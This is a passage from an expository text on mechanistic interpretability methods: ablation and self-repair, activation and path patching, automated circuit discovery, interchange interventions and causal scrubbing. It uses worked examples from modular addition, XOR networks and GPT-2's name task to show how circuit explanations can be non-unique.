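The method can miss an algorithm as well. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, answered 99.6% of questions correctly, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. The original networks' output phases often differed from the expected sum by half a turn. A failed reconstruction may therefore mean only that the researcher assumed the wrong template.

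### When other parts compensate

Ablation can underestimate a part's importance, mainly because other parts compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that might have explained the effect because it rewards networks that can cope with missing parts.

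Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a part's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct logit, with the fall in that logit when they remove the part. If a head directly adds 2 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.8, other parts have made up the remaining 1.2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this comparison to individual heads in several models and found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, though it was incomplete and noisy.

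The best-documented case of other heads compensating for removed ones is the name task in GPT-2 Small, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the right name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

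Testing parts one at a time can miss a backup, because removing one that has no effect while the main heads are working looks the same as removing an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect increases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Performance also dropped sharply when they removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal values, which confirmed that the backups had been compensating.

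These results don't show that the backups were inactive before the removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023), an earlier study, suggests another explanation. Some heads lower a name's logit after earlier heads have raised it. If a researcher removes the earlier heads, the later heads suppress the logit less, so it partly recovers without any part taking on a new function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false and weakened the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict by varying amounts. A setting of λ = 1 leaves those neurons alone, 0 removes the difference between the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 reverses it. Their rule for the contribution of a later part r is

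$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where γ is negative for a counterweight. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the counterweight's opposition shrinks steadily. A dormant backup would instead stay at its normal level until the signal was weak enough and then switch on. Complete removal tests only one point, so it can't tell a straight line from a switch.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at settings in between, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence that much self-repair comes from parts that were already active. They don't rule out true backups, since three of the ten heads didn't follow the rule.

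Opposing parts can also make the results of larger ablations erratic. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed components of small language models in order of their contribution to a prediction. For 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more components restored an answer that a smaller removal had changed. A researcher who stopped at the first change could easily misjudge how much of the network was needed to produce the answer.

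Self-repair is more limited in a one-layer network like Nanda and colleagues'. The neurons work in parallel, so removing one can't change another's activity, and the effects on the logits add up, although the effects on the loss don't. If two groups of neurons each give the right answer a logit lead of 10, removing either group leaves the loss tiny, while removing both brings it up to chance. The remaining group's contribution to the logits is the same after the other is removed, even though the loss makes it look as if the group has compensated. Neurons can respond to the removal of an attention head, however, so a small drop in performance after removing a head needs the same checks as in a larger model.

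## Activation patching: finding where the answer is computed

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, so a drop in performance doesn't show which piece of information the network needed. Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher copies activity between runs on two inputs that differ only in the information of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activity from a run on the same sentence in Italian helps to find where the model represents the language, while copying it from a run on "The Louvre is in" helps to find where the model handles the landmark.

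### Two inputs and three runs

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a clean input and a corrupted input that differ in one respect and have different answers.
2. Run the network on both, saving the activity of every component and the final logits.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activity with its value from the clean run. Everything after that component runs as usual.
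4. Measure how far the logits have moved towards those of the clean run.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference D, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result:

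$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Some studies corrupt the input by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of swapping one token for another. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small's name task. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, but noise split the attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention had an effect of 1.04 after a swap but 0.49 after noise, apparently because the noise had also disrupted other parts of the mechanism. This problem doesn't arise in modular addition, because replacing one number with another always gives a valid question.

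### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, copying corrupted activity into the clean run to see what breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the restoring direction denoising. The two can disagree. Suppose that a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B:

| How C depends on A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
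|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still clean |

The two inputs of an addition problem fit the first row. If the clean question is 3 + 5 and the corrupted question is 10 + 20, restoring only the 3 gives 3 + 20, so the network answers 23 instead of 8. Backup heads roughly fit the second row, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they compensate for only about 70% of a lost effect, so the remaining loss is often large enough to detect.

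A patch that doesn't change the output is therefore ambiguous. In both of the "no effect" cells above, A carries relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting these methods to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, which is wrong in those two cases.

A successful restoration can also overstate a late component's importance, because that component's clean activity already reflects the clean activity of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Corrupting one component at a time identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings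 of both words.

### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The components' direct contributions add up in the logit difference but not in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can increase the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less sensitive, since it changes only when a patch moves one answer above another.

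Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant an effect below −0.027. In the corrupted run the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two known harmful heads had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, but both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

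The logit difference can give false positives. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the network may improve the score by lowering that answer's logit. If the clean and corrupted runs favour their own answers equally, a patch that made all the logits equal would score 0.5 without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the patch raised the correct answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible answers, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

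### Patching the addition model

Take the one-layer network that adds modulo 113, with (3, 5) as the clean input and (10, 5) as the corrupted one. The answers are 8 and 15, so D is the logit of 8 minus the logit of 15. The equations of the network are enough to predict the main results:

| Activity copied from the clean run | Answer in the patched run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the first number | 8 | The two runs differ in nothing else |
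| Embedding of the second number | 15 | It is 5 in both runs |
| Vector at "=" before attention | 15 | It is the same for every question |
| Combined output of the heads at "=" | 8 | The numbers have no other route to the last position |
| Output of the whole MLP block | 8 | The logits depend almost entirely on the neurons |

A clock network, a pizza network and a network that had memorised the addition table would all give these results. The patches trace the route from the first number through the heads and neurons to the logits, but the architecture of a one-layer network already fixes that route. In a deeper network, a sweep over layers and positions can reveal things the architecture doesn't fix, such as the layer at which the information reaches the last token.

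Finer patches depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose that the network's logits are the equally weighted sum of five cosines described earlier, with a separate group of neurons for each key frequency. Restoring the group for frequency k then has an effect proportional to 1 − cos(w_k d), where d is the distance between the clean and corrupted answers:

| Key frequency | Effect with corrupted input (10, 5) | Effect with corrupted input (11, 5) |
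|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 0% |
| 35 | 9% | 55% |
| 41 | 36% | 5% |
| 42 | 33% | 0% |
| 52 | 15% | 39% |

Answers eight places apart almost coincide on the circles for frequencies 14 and 42, so the neurons at those frequencies can't help to distinguish 8 from 16. A researcher who used only (11, 5) would wrongly conclude that these neurons don't matter. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching detects only the components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Averaging the unscaled effects over all 112 wrong first numbers would give the five frequencies equal importance, which is correct for this idealised network.

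The same example shows why the choice of measure matters. With (10, 5), restoring frequency 41 alone produces 36% of the full effect, but the network still scores 15 above 8, so its accuracy doesn't change. If every weight is 10, the probability of 8 also stays below one in a million. Restoring frequencies 41 and 42 together makes the network score 8 above 15, yet neither frequency would have looked important on its own by accuracy or probability.

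### Patches that could separate a clock from a pizza

One informative patch copies only the attention weights from the clean run and leaves in place the content that the heads copy from 10 and 5. In a pizza network with constant attention, this changes nothing because the weights are the same in both runs. In a clock network that multiplies in its heads, the logits should change because the weights supply one of the factors. The researcher should patch all the heads at once. If two heads' products cancel, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, patching only one of them would look like evidence of multiplication. Even if the patch has no effect, the neurons might still be multiplying.

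Another patch tests what the neurons receive. In an ideal clock of this kind, they receive the coordinates of the finished angle, which are the same for any two questions with the same answer. In a pizza, they receive the coordinates of a midpoint, which also depend on the distance between the numbers. The earlier examples 10 + 7 and 2 + 15 both make 17 modulo 59, but at frequency 3 their midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, at (−0.81, 0.37) and (0.44, −0.20).

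Next, we run the network on 10 + 7 and copy in only the horizontal coordinate from the run on 2 + 15. This doesn't affect a clock, because its coordinates are the same in both runs. In a pizza, the midpoint moves to (0.44, 0.37), which is at an angle of 39.7°. Doubling that gives 79.5°, almost exactly the angle of 24. This circle should therefore start to favour 24 over 17, although the other circles would still favour 17. The new midpoint is also close to the one for 19 + 5, so the patch puts this circle in a state close to one that a real input produces.

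The patch would distinguish the two ideal algorithms, but perhaps not the two networks that started the dispute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons' inputs form a disc in both the released clock network and the released pizza network. If they are right, the patch should push both networks towards 24.

### Path patching

Path patching changes a component's output as received by a single later component, whereas ordinary patching changes it for every later component. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier component the sender and the later one the receiver. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the sender's clean output from the receiver's input and add the sender's corrupted output. The receiver's other inputs stay clean. If the logits change, the sender affects the answer through that receiver.

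Path patching distinguishes two arrangements of components A and B that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. To map a whole circuit, researchers start with the logits as the receiver, find the heads that affect them directly, and then treat those heads as the next receivers.

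Even a single connection can consist of several paths, because an attention head uses its inputs in three ways. Its queries and keys determine how much attention each position gets, and its values determine what it copies. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested these uses in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on a symbolic version of the name task. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's query input reduced accuracy by about 100%, from its value input by 93%, and from its key input by 27%. The second head therefore uses the first layer's output to decide where to attend, and also copies content from it. Swapping in activations from another input would be a cleaner test, because subtraction may also have removed constants that the head needed.

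Path patching is slow because the number of paths grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Andersen and colleagues first used a faster pruning method to discard heads it judged unimportant, preferring to keep those whose activity differed between clean and corrupted inputs. This reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation by 60% to 93%. Pruning alone was not a good substitute because, in GPT-2 Small, it kept about 86% of the heads that path patching had found but also many others.

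### Automated search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the removal of connections. It starts with the full graph of components and connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the corrupted value and permanently deletes the connection if the chosen measure stays within a set tolerance. The remaining connections are the circuit. The method has to run the network for every connection it tests, and its result depends on the tolerance and the inputs.

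Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients, with one forward and one backward pass. Seth and colleagues give the score for a connection from u to v as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, M is the measure, and the gradient is taken at v's clean input. The score estimates how much M would fall if v received u's corrupted output.

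The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that M changes in a straight line. For example, if M is the activity of a ReLU neuron whose input is −1 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run, M rises from 0 to 3. But the slope of ReLU at −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example, the slope is 1 for three-quarters of the distance between the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.75. Multiplying that by the distance of 4 gives the correct change of 3. EAP-IG needs one extra gradient calculation for each point.

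Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, used a simpler search. They ranked components by the effect of patching each one, then added them to the circuit from the highest rank down until together they explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They compared ordinary language models with versions they had trained further to use as few attention connections as possible. The sparse versions needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections, and performed almost the same on ordinary text. A large circuit may therefore reflect how a network happened to distribute a computation rather than how much computation the task requires. Ranking components separately can miss pairs that matter only together.

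### Patching a single direction

A network may store a piece of information as a direction that involves many neurons. To test this, researchers patch only the part of the activity that lies along a direction v of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[(h'-h)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Here h is the activity in the current run and h′ is the activity in the other run. Researchers often use gradient descent to find a direction v whose patch changes the answer as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that this can produce a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

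The toy network has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. An input x gives the hidden activity (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on x only through the third.

If we run the network on 3 and patch in the third unit's activity from a run on 10, the units become (3, 0, 10) and the output is 10, as expected. But patching along the diagonal between the first two units instead gives (6.5, 3.5, 3), and the output is also 2 × 3.5 + 3 = 10. This happens because patching along the diagonal carries variation from the disconnected first unit into the second. No real input produces this state, because the second unit is always 0 without the patch.

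Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small's name task. They searched for directions that represent which name comes first, so a successful patch should make the model output the wrong name. They also repeated each patch after deleting the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output.

| Activity patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
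|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly increased the right name's lead, but replacing one direction within it nearly halved the lead. Most of that reduction depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The effect of replacing the direction in the residual stream didn't depend mainly on such a part.

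Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can easily include a disconnected part, because training doesn't keep the network's activity out of directions that later weights ignore. In the toy network, even the third unit has a disconnected part. When they deleted that part, the patch kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

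That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas patching along the line it spans means rescaling it to length 1. The reply states that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the supposedly illusory diagonal, because the output depends on only one direction of hidden activity. The test therefore rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

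The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about how to measure the effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard changing only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% fall in the lead. But GPT-2's average odds for the right name start at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in a typical lead reduces them to about 6.5 to 1. This is a real effect, even though it rarely changes the answer. Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction may have encoded nothing more general than "give the other answer".

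Patching the whole layer gives the best evidence about what a network normally does, because the patch uses activity that a real input produced. The same problem can arise in the modular addition network. Its 512 neurons feed into a stream of width 128, so at least 384 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Anyone who finds a direction by optimisation should also patch the whole component and test the direction on new inputs.

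### Tests on networks with known circuits

To test whether these methods identify the right components, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Published circuits are an uncertain standard. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, some components outside the published name-task circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the activity of the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit doesn't classify that layer.

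One solution is Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into transformer weights that carry out its steps. The circuit is known exactly, but most of the weights are zero, which makes the network unlike a trained one.

InterpBench uses the compiled networks as templates for more realistic ones. Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers so that swapping an internal value between two runs changed the output as it would in the program. They also penalised any change in output when they swapped a component outside the circuit. Without this penalty, those components still affected the answers. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name task.

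They tested five discovery methods on the 16 main networks, scoring how well each method ranked true connections above false ones:

- ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score had about a 74% chance of being the higher of the two.
- ACDC also outperformed a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections.
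- Attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They continued training until the swaps worked perfectly, which left very small gradients and may have put gradient methods at a disadvantage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the MIB benchmark. These scores also measure only how well a method locates the circuit. A clock and a pizza could use the same connections between the same components, so a method could score perfectly on both without distinguishing them.

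InterpBench also shows that a correct circuit can fail a common test, so a low score doesn't prove that a proposed circuit is wrong. Gupta and colleagues kept the true circuit and replaced everything outside it with average values. Accuracy stayed at 97% on one classification task but fell to 63% on another. On a task with numerical answers, it fell to 0% by their strict standard, although about 99% of the outputs were within 0.5 of the original. Replacing many components at once can put a network into an unusual state, even when none of them belongs to the circuit.

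Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their search procedure on small transformers they had trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained networks used different groups of components for the two rules. ACDC-based searches then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This test is coarser than InterpBench because it checks only that the method can separate two mechanisms, but it uses networks that learned their own circuits. The result also lends some support to the team's finding that the varied circuits they extracted from larger language models for a single task seemed to do the same thing.

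*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench to train a program to predict circuits in networks that weren't in its training set. InterpBench had too few distinct model-task pairs for this, so the new benchmark adds more, with 25 cases for training and cross-validation and 16 held out for the final test. Related cases stay on the same side of the split, so a program can't score well just by recognising a near-copy of a network it was trained on.

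## How many explanations pass the tests

Patching can show which components matter. A complete explanation also has to state what each of them computes, and researchers test it by checking whether the network behaves as the explanation predicts. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes. Researchers can check every candidate explanation in very small networks, and thousands can pass.

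### Three tests of an explanation

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The simplest score is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. Another common score uses m, the right answer's average logit lead over the strongest wrong one:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

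The "empty" value comes from ablating the whole network. A circuit scores 1 if its average lead matches the model's, and above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. All such scores depend on the type of ablation. They test whether a set of components is sufficient for the behaviour, but not what the components compute.

Interchange interventions test that second claim. The researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate values, and specifies where the network stores each one. They then run the network on a base input b, but replace one stored value with its value from a run on a source input s, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match:

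$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\big]$$

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket counts as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Take XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with three neurons can compute it:

$$h_1 = a+b,\qquad h_2 = a+b,\qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}\big(3(a+b)-2\big),\qquad \text{output} = h_1+h_2-h_3$$

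When the inputs add up to 0, 1 and 2, $h_3$ is 0, 1 and 4, and the output is 0, 1 and 0, respectively. An output above 0.5 counts as a 1. One possible explanation is that the network computes (a OR b) AND (a NAND b), with $h_1$ storing the OR and $h_3$ storing the NAND. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

We can test this by running the network on (1, 1) with $h_3$ copied in from a run on (0, 1). The output changes from 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the answer becomes 1. The algorithm also gives 1, because 1 OR 1 and 0 NAND 1 are both 1. All 16 pairs match for both stored values, so the IIA is 1. (A neuron with no effect on the output would still match on 11 of the 16 pairs, so IIA scores need a baseline.) We could also say that $h_2$ stores the OR, and the IIA would still be 1.

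Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should not affect the network's performance if the explanation is right. It replaces each component's activity with that component's activity on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent according to the explanation. For components outside the explanation, the replacement can come from any input. The test makes all the replacements at once and measures how much performance the network keeps.

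In the XOR example, causal scrubbing replaces $h_1$ with its value on an input with the same OR, $h_3$ with its value on an input with the same NAND, and $h_2$ with its value on any input. Expected accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, so the explanation fails despite its perfect IIA. But vague explanations can pass causal scrubbing easily. If no two inputs are equivalent under an explanation and it leaves nothing out, there is nothing to replace, so the explanation can't fail.

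### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search began with circuits. It ran every possible sub-network by itself, kept those that made no errors, and looked for ways to label every neuron in each one with a logic gate. A labelling passed if a threshold could divide each neuron's activity into 0s and 1s that matched its gate's output, given the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The second search began with algorithms and looked for neurons that could store their intermediate values with perfect IIA.

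| What passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Sub-networks that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Logic-gate interpretations per sub-network, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect locations for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had locations with perfect IIA, so IIA identified neither the algorithm nor its place in the network. In another XOR network of the same size, four of the 56 formulas within a depth limit had perfect IIA, at a total of 12 locations.

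As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so passing these tests doesn't show that training built the proposed mechanism.

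### Two explanations that contradict each other

In the second XOR network, one circuit had 24 valid interpretations. Two of these agree that the first hidden layer computes NAND and NOR (which is 1 only when both inputs are 0). They disagree about the two neurons in the next layer, called P and Q here:

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | P, explanation 1 | Q, explanation 1 | P, explanation 2 | Q, explanation 2 | Answer |
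|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In explanation 1, the output neuron inverts P and ignores Q. In explanation 2, it copies Q and ignores P.

Both explanations fit the same activity because P and Q each have three levels, and the explanations use different thresholds to separate 0 from 1. P is lowest when the inputs differ, higher for (0, 0) and highest for (1, 1). P's threshold is 0.151 in explanation 1, between the lowest and middle levels, and 0.397 in explanation 2, between the middle and highest.

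An intervention that copies P's activity from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) could separate the two explanations. The answer should change from 1 to 0 under explanation 1 and stay at 1 under explanation 2. The circuit search didn't include interventions, so this contradiction is evidence against relying on consistent labels, not against interchange interventions. Both explanations could also be wrong. The output neuron may add up the three-level activities of P and Q, much as the hand-built network adds its neurons, and no explanation made only of 0s and 1s can express that.

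### From tiny networks to transformers

Some of these explanations probably pass only because XOR is so simple. It has four possible inputs and two possible answers, so a sub-network that computed a random function would have a 1 in 16 chance of being perfect. Modular addition has far more inputs and possible answers, so a circuit is very unlikely to be perfect by luck. Comparing logits instead of answers would make the test even stricter. Méloux and colleagues also deleted everything outside each circuit, which amounts to zero ablation and can give misleading results.

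Small transformers are likely to have this redundancy too. If Nanda and colleagues' addition network can lose any one of its 44 neurons for frequency 14 without making a mistake, that alone gives 44 different circuits with perfect accuracy. But all 44 would fit the same description of the algorithm, so the number of circuits can be much larger than the number of competing algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues looked for multiple valid circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in its wide early layers, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have three neurons each. Any valid circuit for the early layers could be joined to each of these. This shows that a larger network can have many valid circuits, but the ones they counted were all in a part as small as the XOR networks.

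*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pre-trained language models from three families more directly. It tests every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Different inputs, different circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the choice of inputs affects which circuit a search finds. They used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to supply the sixth. They made prompts from four groups of words, which were matched for length and ranged from rarer to more common in the training data. A control group drew on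 all four. They ran three ACDC searches for each of the five groups in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits varied a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word group shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different groups shared 36.6%. The gap between same-group and different-group pairs was reliable in every model but never more than 3.2 percentage points, so most of the variation also appeared when the search was repeated with words from the same group.

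They then checked whether connections found for only one word group were specialised for it. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one group, and measured accuracy on every group. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own group and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original group. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the range was 94% to 99%.

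Whole circuits were less interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. The asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on the agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

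They conclude that the different circuits implement the same computation. There is good evidence that the circuits do nearly the same job, but weaker evidence that they share a single mechanism. Every word group requires the same copying rule, so two different mechanisms for copying would also transfer between groups. The control networks with two rules don't settle this, because their rules required different answers.

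The study's interchange interventions have a similar limitation. Swapping the activity at the last token between word groups made the four larger models give the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But in most of the models, the swaps worked best at or near the last layer, where they may only have copied an answer the model had already computed.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies restore the entire output of each component in the circuit, including signals along connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with restoring only the selected connections. For the connections common to all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they restored the entire output.

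Mahale (2026), however, concludes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the different circuits found for GPT-2 Small's name task are not one mechanism described in different words. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of performance, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 48% of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

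The low overlap partly reflects differences in size. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and a circuit of ten and a circuit of 1,000 can have at most 1% of their combined connections in common. When Mahale held size fixed, the circuits led to more consistent conclusions than random ones did. The four performance measures used to select circuits also varied in strictness. One rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates, while another rejected 78%, so many of the circuits might have failed a stricter measure.

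In the four larger models, by contrast, each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The two results are therefore compatible, since circuits that pass a lenient test are not largely interchangeable but those that perform well may be.

### Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

A circuit can be faithful on average and still fail to explain why the model goes wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement separately on the prompts a model gets right and those it gets wrong. On the name task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. They tested circuits on all 884 errors and 10,000 correct answers, including a circuit from Edge Pruning, a method that learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. The results with mean ablation were:

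| Circuit | Faithfulness (F) | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published manual circuit, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 264 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. The circuits reproduced fewer than half, usually giving the right name where the model gave the wrong one. Overall agreement does not reveal this, since a rule that always picked the right name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts.

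One possible reason is that mistakes tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that had similar margins. This narrowed several of the gaps on multiple-choice science questions, but every circuit still had a gap on the name task. On a task of completing the documentation of a Python function, however, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers.

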